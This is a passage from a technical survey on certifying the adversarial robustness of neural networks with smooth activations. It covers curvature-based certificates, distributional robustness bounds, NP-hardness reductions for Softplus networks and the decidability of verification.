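Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the correct class, $t$ is the rival class, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of $K$ requires the derivative of each norm $\|W\|$. This derivative is $uv^T$, where $v$ is the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of $Wv$. The weights change little between training steps, so one update of the previous $u$ and $v$ is enough.

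Their full method, curvature-based robust training, also replaces each training input with the solution of the attack problem. The network trains on difficult perturbations while the penalty keeps its curvature low.

The effect is large, as the table shows for sigmoid networks on MNIST with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. CROWN is an earlier method that propagates simple upper and lower bounds through the network. Wherever a penalty applies, its strength is γ = 0.01.

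| Layers | Training | Average radius, CROWN | Average radius, curvature | Certified accuracy, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 0.28 | 0.49 | 54.2% |
| 2 | penalty only | 0.33 | 0.85 | 83.5% |
| 2 | full method | 0.43 | 1.55 | 95.6% |
| 3 | ordinary | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0% |
| 3 | penalty only | 0.40 | 1.08 | 88.3% |
| 3 | full method | 0.40 | 1.24 | 95.0% |
| 4 | ordinary | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0% |
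| 4 | penalty only | 0.41 | 1.05 | 89.6% |
| 4 | full method | 0.40 | 1.06 | 93.4% |

For ordinary networks with three or four layers, CROWN gives much larger radii than the curvature certificate. With even a weak penalty, the curvature certificate gives the larger radii. Standard accuracy stays between 97.4 and 98.6 percent throughout, so the penalty has little effect on it on this dataset.

Ordinary adversarial training does not have this effect. A three-layer sigmoid network trained on perturbations from a standard gradient attack withstood that attack on 96.1 percent of test images, but its certified accuracy was 0 percent. With the full method, the figures were 95.7 and 95.0 percent, so the certificate covered almost every image on which the attack failed.

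### Comparison with certified training of ReLU networks

Singla and Feizi also compared Softplus networks trained with their method against ReLU networks trained with two earlier methods, COAP and CROWN-IBP. Both earlier methods train a network against an outer bound on the outputs that perturbations can produce. The table gives the 2020 results on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, with the better ReLU method at each depth.

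| Layers | Softplus, accuracy | Softplus, certified | Best ReLU, accuracy | Best ReLU, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

This advantage comes from combining the penalty with a certificate that benefits from low curvature, not from switching to Softplus alone. When Singla and Feizi trained Softplus networks with CROWN-IBP, certified accuracy was 41 to 42 percent, slightly lower than for ReLU networks trained the same way.

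The advantage is also smaller in easier and harder settings. At radius 0.5 on MNIST, the Softplus networks reached 93 to 96 percent and the best ReLU networks 90 to 91 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the Softplus networks of the three depths reached 54.4, 53.4 and 49.6 percent at radius 1.58, while the ReLU networks reached 48 to 49 percent.

Deeper networks need a stronger penalty. With γ = 0.01, the four-layer Softplus network had a certified accuracy of 6.3 percent at radius 1.58. Raising γ to 0.07 increased this to 53.2 percent and reduced ordinary accuracy from 97.8 to 95.6 percent. Certified accuracy still fell with depth, which is consistent with the weight-norm bound being loose in deep networks.

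Singla and Feizi also compared their method with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the most common answer with high probability. At radius 0.5, their method did better on networks with two or three layers and slightly worse on those with four. For example, the four-layer tanh network reached 91.4 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for smoothing. Smoothing used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001, while the curvature certificates involve no sampling.

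### How often the certificates were exact

Singla and Feizi counted how often the solution met the exactness condition on the MNIST test set. The attack problem used a radius of 0.5.

| Sigmoid network | γ | Accuracy | Exact attack | Exact certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0 | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 layers | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 layers | 0 | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
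| 3 layers | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 layers | 0 | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 layers | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The condition $r\,|m| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|$ explains the pattern. The unpenalised four-layer network had a bound of about 344,000, so a boundary point at distance 0.5 would need a slope of about 172,000. The penalised two-layer network had a bound of about 2.9, so a slope of 1.5 would be enough at the same distance. The attack problem was exact more often because many boundary points were farther away than 0.5.

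The share of exact certificates increased with the penalty. For two-layer networks, it rose from 2.2 percent without a penalty to 15.7 percent at γ = 0.01 and 31.6 percent at γ = 0.02. However, the penalty changes the network, so these exact certificates are for networks trained to be easy to certify. How these results fit with the NP-hardness of exact verification depends on the inputs where the condition fails.

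### Limits of the 2020 experiments

In these experiments, the default rival was the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. A complete certificate for MNIST would have to cover all nine rivals, and an "exact" certificate is exact only for the rival considered. The runner-up is usually, but not always, the nearest rival. For the two-layer sigmoid network trained with the full method, the average radius was 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random rival and 2.41 against the class with the lowest score. These averages suggest that including every rival would change the results only modestly, but they don't rule out a closer rival for a particular image.

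The average radii come from just 150 correctly classified images. All the networks are fully connected with at most three hidden layers, and the main datasets contain small greyscale images.

Results on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs, were much weaker. Singla and Feizi tested only the penalty there, without training on perturbed inputs. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 26.5, 18.3 and 21.1 percent for networks with two, three and four layers. Ordinary accuracy was at most 50.3 percent, because fully connected networks are poorly suited to these images. Certified accuracy was 12 to 22 percentage points below accuracy under attack.

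Curvature bounds that hold only near the input improved some certificates. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi bounded each unit's second derivative over a ball around the input and recomputed the certificate. The average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58 for an ordinary sigmoid network, but only from 1.67 to 1.68 for one trained with γ = 0.02. In deeper networks, the gain was insignificant.

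To refine the radius with local curvature bounds, Singla and Feizi start from the ball they have already certified, compute a larger radius from the curvature inside it, and repeat with the larger ball. Each bound holds only inside the ball used to compute it, so the final radius is valid only if it fits inside that ball.

### A quadratic bound for two-layer ReLU networks

ReLU has no curvature bound, but quadratic functions can still bound it from above and below over a limited range. Singla and Feizi use these quadratic bounds in an appendix to certify ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

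They first assume a ball of radius ρ around $x_0$. The input to unit $i$ then lies between

$$l_i = w_i^T x_0 + b_i - \rho\|w_i\| \quad\text{and}\quad u_i = w_i^T x_0 + b_i + \rho\|w_i\|.$$

If $l_i$ is positive or $u_i$ is negative, the unit is linear throughout the ball. Otherwise, a quadratic function bounds it from above and another bounds it from below. For example, if $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper bound is

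$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{(z + 1)(z + 9)}{16}.$$

The two sides are equal at both ends of the range. At the kink, the bound is 0.56, while the straight line through the same end points gives 0.75.

To bound the margin from below, the method uses the lower bound for units with a positive weight in the margin and the upper bound for units with a negative weight. The sum is a quadratic function of the input that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. The certificate problem becomes

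$$\min_x \tfrac12\|x - x_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12 x^T P x + q^T x + c = 0.$$

The matrix $P$ may have negative eigenvalues, so this problem may not be convex, but it is one of the few non-convex problems that can be solved exactly and efficiently, using a result known as the S-procedure. The solution is exact for the quadratic bound but not for the ReLU network.

The quadratic bound holds only inside the assumed ball of radius ρ, so the method finds the certified radius by bisection, starting from the range 0 to 5. If the distance computed from the bound is larger than ρ, the ball is safe and the method tries a larger one. Otherwise it tries a smaller one.

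On a two-layer ReLU network for MNIST, the quadratic method certified an average radius of 0.59 against the runner-up class, compared with 0.50 for a version of CROWN adapted to ReLU. For the other rival classes, the improvement was about 21 percent. The quadratic method took 2.3 to 3.6 seconds per image and CROWN took about 0.2 seconds, although differences in batching make the times hard to compare.

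*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization (2024)* shows that, for a two-layer network with polynomial activation, a convex program computes the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary in polynomial time. When the polynomial is quadratic, the margin is a quadratic function of the input, so a quadratic constraint represents the network without approximation. Unlike Singla and Feizi's certificate, this result does not depend on a condition that may fail for some inputs.

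### Second-order certificates since 2020

The main advance since 2020 has been extending curvature bounds to other architectures. Singla and Feizi's bound could be applied to a convolutional layer only if the layer was written as a very large ordinary weight matrix. The layer-by-layer bound of Entesari and colleagues applies directly to convolutional networks and to residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output.

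A CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, trained with the curvature bound as a penalty, reached a certified accuracy of 49.5 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 17.0 percent at 108/255. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants reached 36.3 and 7.4 percent on the same architecture. The curvature-penalised network's ordinary accuracy was 61.2 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for a network trained without any robustness method. This drop was much larger than on MNIST.

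The progress was mainly in handling harder images and convolutional layers. The largest of these networks had four million parameters, not many more than the roughly 2.9 million in Singla and Feizi's four-layer MNIST network. The radii were smaller, at 108/255, or about 0.42.

Entesari and colleagues also dropped the optimisation over η and used the closed-form radius. This takes one gradient evaluation for each rival instead of hundreds, but gives up the exact answers that the optimisation sometimes finds. They considered using the closed form to reward large certified radii directly during training, but chose to penalise the global curvature bound instead because calculating a radius for every training image can take a lot of compute.

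Another approach uses curvature bounds inside a search that divides the input region into smaller pieces. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) bounds the Hessian separately on each piece, for smooth activations including Softplus. A smaller piece narrows the range of each unit's input, which narrows the range of its slope. For example, if the input to a Softplus unit with β = 1 stays between 2 and 5, its slope stays between 0.88 and 0.99 instead of anywhere from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is at most 0.105 instead of 0.25.

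Repeatedly dividing the region brings the upper and lower bounds on the network's output within any chosen positive tolerance of each other. This gives much stronger guarantees than a single certificate, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input coordinates, so the method suits controllers with a few inputs better than networks that take images as input.

In 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab added the Hessian's rate of change to this kind of search, but tested it only on the quadrotor controller, which has six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. They found that solving the resulting problem more precisely took more computation and improved only modestly on a closed-form bound. Their implementation runs on CPUs, and they list GPUs as a way to speed it up.

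Second-order information has also had limited value in randomised smoothing. Singla and Feizi proved that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ bounds the curvature of the smoothed classifier, so that its Hessian's eigenvalues lie between $-1/s^2$ and $1/s^2$, even if the original network uses ReLU. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing (2020)* derives the largest certificate that follows from a smoothed classifier's class probability and gradient at the input. This certificate improved only slightly on those that don't use the gradient.

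The largest certified networks rely on Lipschitz constants alone. *LipNeXt (2026)* extends this approach to models with a billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest network in Entesari and colleagues' experiments. The method relies on an architecture for which the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds stays tight, so its certificates need neither a gradient at the input nor a curvature bound.

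## How do smooth activations certify robustness on average over a data distribution?

A curvature bound can also certify a limit on a network's average loss when an adversary may shift the whole data distribution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) introduced this kind of certificate. It resembles the attack problem in the previous section, where a multiplier on the distance made the search for the worst perturbation convex, but here one multiplier applies to every example in the dataset.

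### How far a distribution can move

Let $\ell(x)$ be the network's loss on an input $x$ with a known label, for example the cross-entropy, and let $P_0$ be the distribution of the data. The adversary replaces $P_0$ with another distribution $P$, and pays a cost $c(x, x_0)$ for moving an example from $x_0$ to $x$. A transport plan π pairs the points of $P_0$ with the points of $P$, so that moving each $x_0$ to its partner turns one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

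$$W_c(P, P_0) = \inf_\pi \mathbb{E}_{(x, x_0) \sim \pi}\,[c(x, x_0)].$$

If the cost of moving an example from $x_0$ to $x$ is $\tfrac12\|x - x_0\|^2$, then moving every example by a distance of 1 has an average cost of 0.5. Moving one example in a hundred by a distance of 10 and leaving the rest unchanged has the same average cost. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary can change only the inputs.

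The aim is to bound the largest expected loss over all distributions $P$ with $W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho$. In this section, $\rho$ is a limit on the average cost, not the radius of a ball.

### From distributions back to single examples

A search over all distributions near $P_0$ looks much harder than a search over a ball, but it splits into a separate problem for each example. For a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$, define

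$$\phi_\gamma(x_0) = \sup_x \bigl[\ell(x) - \gamma\,c(x, x_0)\bigr].$$

This is the best an adversary can do against $x_0$ if each unit of transport cost reduces the gain by γ. It follows from the definition that every pair of points satisfies

$$\ell(x) \le \phi_\gamma(x_0) + \gamma\,c(x, x_0).$$

Averaging both sides over the cheapest plan gives the expected loss under $P$ on the left. On the right, the average cost is at most ρ. Therefore

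$$\sup_{W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x)] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(x_0)].$$

Every γ gives a valid upper bound on the worst expected loss, and the smallest of these bounds equals it. The certificate requires only the upper bound. Sinha and colleagues take the equality from Blanchet and Murthy and give another proof for convex costs.

### Why the loss has to be smooth

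As with the certificates for single inputs, the bound is valid only if the search finds the true maximum in $\phi_\gamma$. Suppose the gradient of the loss is $L$-Lipschitz. The cost $c(x, x_0) = \tfrac12\|x - x_0\|^2$ has the identity as its Hessian, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $\ell(x) - \gamma c(x, x_0)$ are at most $L - \gamma$. If $\gamma \ge L$, the expression is concave and gradient ascent with suitable steps finds its maximum. If $\gamma > L$, it is strongly concave, so the maximum is unique and the error of gradient ascent shrinks by a constant factor at each step. A larger $\gamma$ makes the maximum easier to find but keeps the perturbations smaller.

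For a one-dimensional example, let $\gamma = 1$ and $x_0 = -0.1$. With the loss $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the expression to maximise is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12(x + 0.1)^2.$$

It has a local maximum at $x = -0.1$, where it is 0, and a higher one at $x = 0.9$, where it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Gradient ascent from $x_0$ never moves, because the slopes of the loss and of the cost are both zero there. The certificate would then be wrong. For a budget of ρ = 0.5, the search would give a bound of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, but moving the example by 1 uses exactly this budget and raises the loss to 0.9.

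With the loss $\mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ and β = 1, the second derivative of the loss is at most 1/4. The second derivative of the whole expression is therefore between −1 and −3/4, so there is only one maximum. It lies where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} = x + 0.1,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.529$. The value there is 0.992 − 0.198 = 0.794. Gradient ascent from −0.1 with a step size of 1 passes through 0.375, 0.493, 0.521 and 0.527, so it is close to the maximum after four steps.

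This relies on a moderate β, because $L = \beta/4$ and so γ = 1 guarantees concavity only up to β = 4. At β = 100, Softplus is so close to ReLU that the local maximum near −0.1 returns, and gradient ascent can stop there.

### The ReLU problem is NP-hard

In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues prove that when an adversary can change each input coordinate of a ReLU network within its own limits, finding the largest loss the adversary can cause is NP-hard for some choices of the weights. Their proof relies on the 3-SAT reduction by Katz and colleagues, which contained the mistake described earlier, but the repaired reduction leads to the same conclusion.

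The lemma is about a box with no transport cost, while $\phi_\gamma$ subtracts a cost and has no box. The one-hidden-layer network built earlier from a 3-SAT formula shows that this version is NP-hard too. Use its output $y(x)$ as the loss, start from the centre of the cube, and set γ = 2. Writing $u_i = x_i - \tfrac12$, the expression to maximise becomes

$$\sum_i \bigl(|u_i| - u_i^2\bigr) - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

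Each term of the first sum is at most 1/4, and reaches 1/4 only when $u_i = \pm\tfrac12$, meaning $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The clause terms can only lower the total. With $n$ variables, the maximum is therefore $n/4$ if the formula is satisfiable and less than $n/4$ if it is not. Rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any other positive γ, so no fixed penalty makes the problem easy for ReLU networks in general.

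### The certificate

For the Softplus example, the certificate with γ = 1 is 0.794 + ρ. The table compares it with the true worst expected loss for a dataset that contains only $x_0 = -0.1$. The last column is based only on the slope of Softplus being at most 1, which limits the increase in expected loss to $\sqrt{2\rho}$.

| Budget ρ | True worst expected loss | Certificate, γ = 1 | Lipschitz bound |
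|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.794 | 0.644 |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.894 | 1.092 |
| 0.198 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 1.274 |
| 0.5 | 1.241 | 1.294 | 1.644 |

The certificate is exact at ρ = 0.198, the transport cost of moving $x_0$ to the maximiser at 0.529. For a larger dataset, each γ produces a set of worst-case examples, and the certificate is exact for that dataset when ρ equals the average transport cost of reaching them. Sinha and colleagues call this average, $\hat\rho_n$, the achieved level of robustness. In practice, the user chooses γ and then finds the budget it corresponds to.

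These values are for a known dataset, but the distribution that produced the data is usually unknown. With $n$ training examples, the paper proves that

$$\sup_{W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x)] \le \gamma\rho + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(x_i) + \epsilon_n(t)$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$. The result assumes that the loss is bounded, and it holds for all weights, all γ and all ρ at once, so it remains valid for weights chosen by training on the same data. The term $\epsilon_n(t)$ covers the difference between the sample and the distribution. If the loss is Lipschitz in the $d$ weights and the weights stay within a bounded set, this term shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$.

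That rate is far too slow for modern networks. With a million weights and 60,000 images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4.1 before multiplying by the constants in the theorem, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that $\epsilon_n(t)$ may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest applying the dual bound directly to a set of test examples, which removes this term but gives a guarantee only for shifts of that set.

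A later paper, *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), proves finite-data guarantees that also cover non-smooth losses, including those of ReLU networks. The budget these guarantees require shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. So the statistical part of the argument doesn't need a smooth activation, but computing $\phi_\gamma$ by gradient ascent still does.

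### How this differs from a certificate for each input

A bound on the average loss can limit the number of errors, but it does not identify which inputs are safe. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst expected loss is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14 percent, of the shifted data can be misclassified. If the bound is 0.69 or higher, every input could be misclassified.

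The adversary is also stronger than one who can move each input only within a fixed ball, because all the inputs share one budget. If the cost is the squared distance and the budget is an average of 0.01 per image, an adversary could move each of 10,000 images by 0.1, or use the whole budget to move a single image by 10. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes the usual per-input setting as a limiting case of Wasserstein robustness, where the budget applies to the largest distance moved instead of an average.

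Attacks are more effective in practice when the perturbation budget is shared across images. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand per-image perturbations. When every image could change by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, accuracy was between 57 and 71 percent. When 8/255 was instead the limit on the root mean square of these changes across images, accuracy fell to between 43 and 53 percent. An adversary with a shared budget can leave images that the network already misclassifies unchanged and make larger changes to images far from the decision boundary.

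### Training and experiments

The certificate also leads to a training method, which uses gradient ascent to find the maximiser in $\phi_\gamma$ for each training example and then takes an ordinary training step on that perturbed example. If γ > L and the loss also varies smoothly with the weights, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems, up to a fixed error from solving the maximisation inexactly. The method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

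Their first experiment used two-dimensional points from a normal distribution, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. They removed the points close to the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes. The networks had two hidden layers with four and two units, and used either ReLU or ELU throughout. About 70 percent of the points were in the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outside of the gap.

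For both activations, the new method pushed the boundary further out than ordinary training or training on a single gradient step. With ELU, the boundary was close to a circle. With ReLU, it came closer to the data in some directions than in others. The authors attribute this to the lack of a guarantee for ReLU, where gradient ascent can miss the worst perturbation. This is plausible, but the experiment only plots the boundaries of a few very small networks, so it cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

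The second experiment trained a convolutional ELU network on MNIST with γ of about 0.37. Every method compared, including ordinary training, reached at least 99 percent test accuracy. Under gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the one trained with the new method made the fewest. The certificate stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss at every budget shown, but the plots left out the term $\epsilon_n(t)$.

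The inner problem was strongly concave for 98 percent of the MNIST training points. For the other 2 percent, gradient ascent was not guaranteed to find the maximum, so the computed average may be slightly too low to be a valid bound. The paper's suggested check for strong concavity is also approximate, because it computes the Hessian only at each training point, while the theorem needs a bound on the curvature everywhere the search might reach.

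The bounds from the earlier sections could provide a rigorous value of $L$. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\mathrm{Softplus}(-f)$ with β = 1, where $f$ is the margin. If the margin has Lipschitz constant Λ and curvature bound $K$, differentiating twice gives

$$L \le \tfrac14\Lambda^2 + K.$$

For deep networks trained without a curvature penalty, this would usually be far too large. Singla and Feizi's four-layer MNIST network, for example, had a $K$ of about 344,000. At the maximiser, the distance from $x_0$ equals the slope of the loss divided by γ, so with γ that large, even a slope of 10 would move an image by only 0.00003.

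### Large perturbations

A larger budget requires a smaller γ, and once γ falls below $L$, the inner problem may no longer be concave. Sinha and colleagues state that their method then becomes a heuristic like the other methods. When they halved γ on MNIST to about 0.18, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10 percent of the data, and the differences between the training methods became less clear. Their method handled large perturbations, especially large ℓ∞ ones, less well than methods trained directly on ℓ∞ attacks.

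The concavity argument fails when the cost is the squared ℓ∞ distance, however large γ is. This distance depends only on the coordinate that changes most, so subtracting it does not add downward curvature in every direction. The paper uses a separate heuristic for this cost.

### Smoothing a ReLU network with noise

Averaging over Gaussian noise on the input also bounds the curvature of a ReLU classifier, so the loss can be made smooth without replacing the activation. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) use this in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, the noise-averaged loss has a $2M/s^2$-Lipschitz gradient, so a large enough γ makes the inner problem concave.

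They used this method to train ReLU and ELU versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, then measured accuracy under gradient attacks.

| ℓ2 attack radius | ReLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.22% | 85.96% |
| 0.5 | 76.84% | 73.48% |
| 1.0 | 64.66% | 54.65% |
| 1.5 | 48.29% | 33.15% |

ELU was slightly better without an attack, but ReLU's advantage grew with the radius. The ReLU network also trained faster and reached a lower training loss. A smooth activation can therefore reduce accuracy under attack when noise already makes the loss smooth.

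These figures are evidence of which network resists attacks better, but they are not certified accuracies and don't show which network is easier to certify. The training settings fell well outside the range of the theory. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ was 1.5, so with squared distance as the cost, the concavity condition would hold only if the loss never exceeded 0.015. The certificate's budget also has to cover the noise itself, which adds about 31 to the expected squared distance on a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 coordinates), compared with 2.25 for an attack at radius 1.5.

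Yang and colleagues also argue that a distributional certificate is more informative than the usual per-input certificate for a noise-smoothed classifier, because the per-input certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy already addresses this objection, since it counts only correctly classified inputs.

### Methods that do not need a smooth loss

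Two recent approaches avoid the concavity condition. Bai and colleagues point out that a fixed γ may be far from the best choice for the budget a user wants. They start from the budget and estimate the worst expected loss from the size of the loss gradient on each example. This requires a Lipschitz loss but not a Lipschitz gradient. Twenty further epochs of training with this method raised one network's accuracy from 43.0 to 50.5 percent under the distributional attack and from 57.1 to 60.0 percent under the per-input attack. However, the estimate is accurate only for small budgets and, as Chu notes, it is not an upper bound, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

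Chu gives true upper bounds that require neither a smooth nor a Lipschitz loss. The method bounds how much each layer's output can change when its input moves by a distance $t$, then combines these bounds through the network. For a sigmoid layer, this bound is tighter than the Lipschitz bound because the sigmoid levels off. If every input coordinate moves by at most 4, each output changes by at most 0.76, while the Lipschitz constant of 1/4 allows a change of 1. Softplus gets no such improvement because its slope approaches 1 for large inputs, so its bound over the whole input space is $t$, the same as for ReLU.

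## Does a smooth activation remove the worst-case hardness?

A smooth activation does not remove the worst-case hardness. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide robustness for every Softplus network, or even estimate the smallest margin in a ball to within a fixed error. A sharp Softplus is almost a ReLU, so a ReLU network that encodes a 3-SAT formula still works when a sharp Softplus replaces each ReLU.

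### A 3-SAT reduction for Softplus networks

Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, each containing three different variables. As before, $s_j(x)$ is the sum of the literals in clause $j$. Let $d_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The earlier reduction gave these distances a weight of 1. A weight of $m$ makes the argument simpler:

$$y(x) = -m\sum_i d_i - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

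For inputs between 0 and 1, $d_i = \tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i)$, so $y$ is the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers $y$. It removes the penalty $m\sum_i d_i$. It can lower a clause's sum by at most the total distance the clause's variables moved, which is at most $\sum_i d_i$. So the $m$ clause penalties together grow by at most $m\sum_i d_i$, which is the size of the penalty removed.

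The maximum over the cube is therefore at a corner, where each failed clause lowers the value by exactly 1. This maximum is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1 if it is not.

Now replace every ReLU with Softplus at sharpness $\beta = 8nm$. Softplus exceeds ReLU by at most $\log(2)/\beta$. The $2n$ distance units have output weights of size $m$ and the $m$ clause units have weights of size 1, so the output moves by at most

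$$\frac{(2nm + m)\log 2}{8nm} = \Bigl(\frac14 + \frac1{8n}\Bigr)\log 2.$$

This is below 0.21, since $n$ is at least 3. The maximum of the Softplus network is therefore above −1/4 if the formula is satisfiable and below −3/4 if it is not. A method that estimated this maximum to within 1/4 would solve 3-SAT.

For the earlier example formula, $n = 4$, $m = 3$ and β = 96. The replacement hardly changes the output:

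| Point | $y$ with ReLU | $y$ with Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0), satisfies the formula | 0 | −0.007 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), fails one clause | −1 | −1.000 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0.5), leaves the fourth variable undecided | −1.5 | −1.457 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the centre | −6 | −5.827 |

This becomes a robustness question if class A has the constant score −1/2 and class B has the score $y(x)$. The margin of A falls below −1/4 somewhere in the cube if the formula is satisfiable, and stays above 1/4 otherwise. Verification is therefore NP-hard even if we allow wrong answers whenever the smallest margin is within 1/4 of zero.

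The proof also works for ordinary Softplus, with β = 1, because we can move the large β into the weights and biases. Softplus with sharpness β at $z$ equals $1/\beta$ times ordinary Softplus at $\beta z$. Multiplying the first-layer weights and biases by β and dividing the output weights by β therefore gives the same function with β = 1. The same scaling brings SiLU within $0.28/\beta$ of ReLU, GELU within $0.17/\beta$ and ELU within $1/\beta$, so the proof covers them too, with a slightly larger β for ELU.

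Most of the smooth certificates use ℓ2 balls, and the reduction extends to these as well. Over the whole real line, the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 is

$$d_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 1).$$

With this formula, the rounding argument holds for every real input, so the maximum is the same over any ball that contains the cube. The extra units require a larger sharpness, and $\beta = 20nm$ keeps the error below 1/4.

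### Verification with an error tolerance

In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) stated that finding the range of a network's output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for Lipschitz networks, which include ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. But the hard networks in their proof use ReLU, so the result does not by itself rule out a fast method for smooth networks. The Softplus reduction rules out such a method unless P = NP.

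Their hardness proof also needs a repair, separate from the problem with signs that Sälzer and Lange found. In their network, a positive input means true and a negative one means false. Each clause unit adds up the sizes of its true literals, and the final output is the negative of the smallest clause value. They argue that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the output cannot reach 0. However, setting every input to 0 gives an output of 0 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

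Using the minimum instead fixes this. If an assignment satisfies the formula, encoding it as inputs of 1 and −1 gives an output of −1 or less. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input leaves some clause with no true literal, so the output is 0 everywhere. Estimating the minimum with an error below 1/2 distinguishes these two cases, so it is NP-hard.

The argument for membership in NP is also incomplete. Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs to change and in what order, then search along one input at a time. But these searches are nested, so each value tried for one input requires a complete search over the next, and the running time multiplies with every input.

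Rounding gives a simpler argument. If some input in the ball has a margin of zero or less, we can round its coordinates to enough digits that the margin stays below the tolerance. The Lipschitz constant determines how many digits we need, and the number is polynomial in the size of the network. A computer can evaluate Softplus quickly to that precision, so the rounded input is a short proof that the smallest margin is below the tolerance. With a tolerance, Softplus verification is therefore NP-complete, like ReLU verification.

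The nested search can still be fast when few inputs change. On six small ReLU networks with two inputs, it took about five seconds on average. In tests on reduced MNIST images, the networks had up to 19 layers, but only eight pixels could change. The method needs only a Lipschitz constant, so it applies to both ReLU and smooth networks.

### Exact answers and Tarski's problem

Without a tolerance, smooth networks can be harder to verify than ReLU networks because of ties, where the smallest margin is exactly zero. A program can evaluate the margin on finer and finer grids and use the Lipschitz constant to bound it between grid points. This eventually finds a violation if the smallest margin is negative and proves robustness if it is positive, but it may run forever on a tie.

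Linear programming detects such ties in ReLU networks. Wurm points out that with activations built from exponentials, it may be impossible even to determine which class has the highest score at a given input.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues connected this difficulty to an old question in logic. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. Tarski proved that the truth of statements about the real numbers is decidable if they use only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical operators. He then asked whether this remains so when the exponential function is added. The question has been open since the 1950s, and Bollig still described its status as unknown in April 2026.

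Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. NLReLU is the function $\log(1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$.

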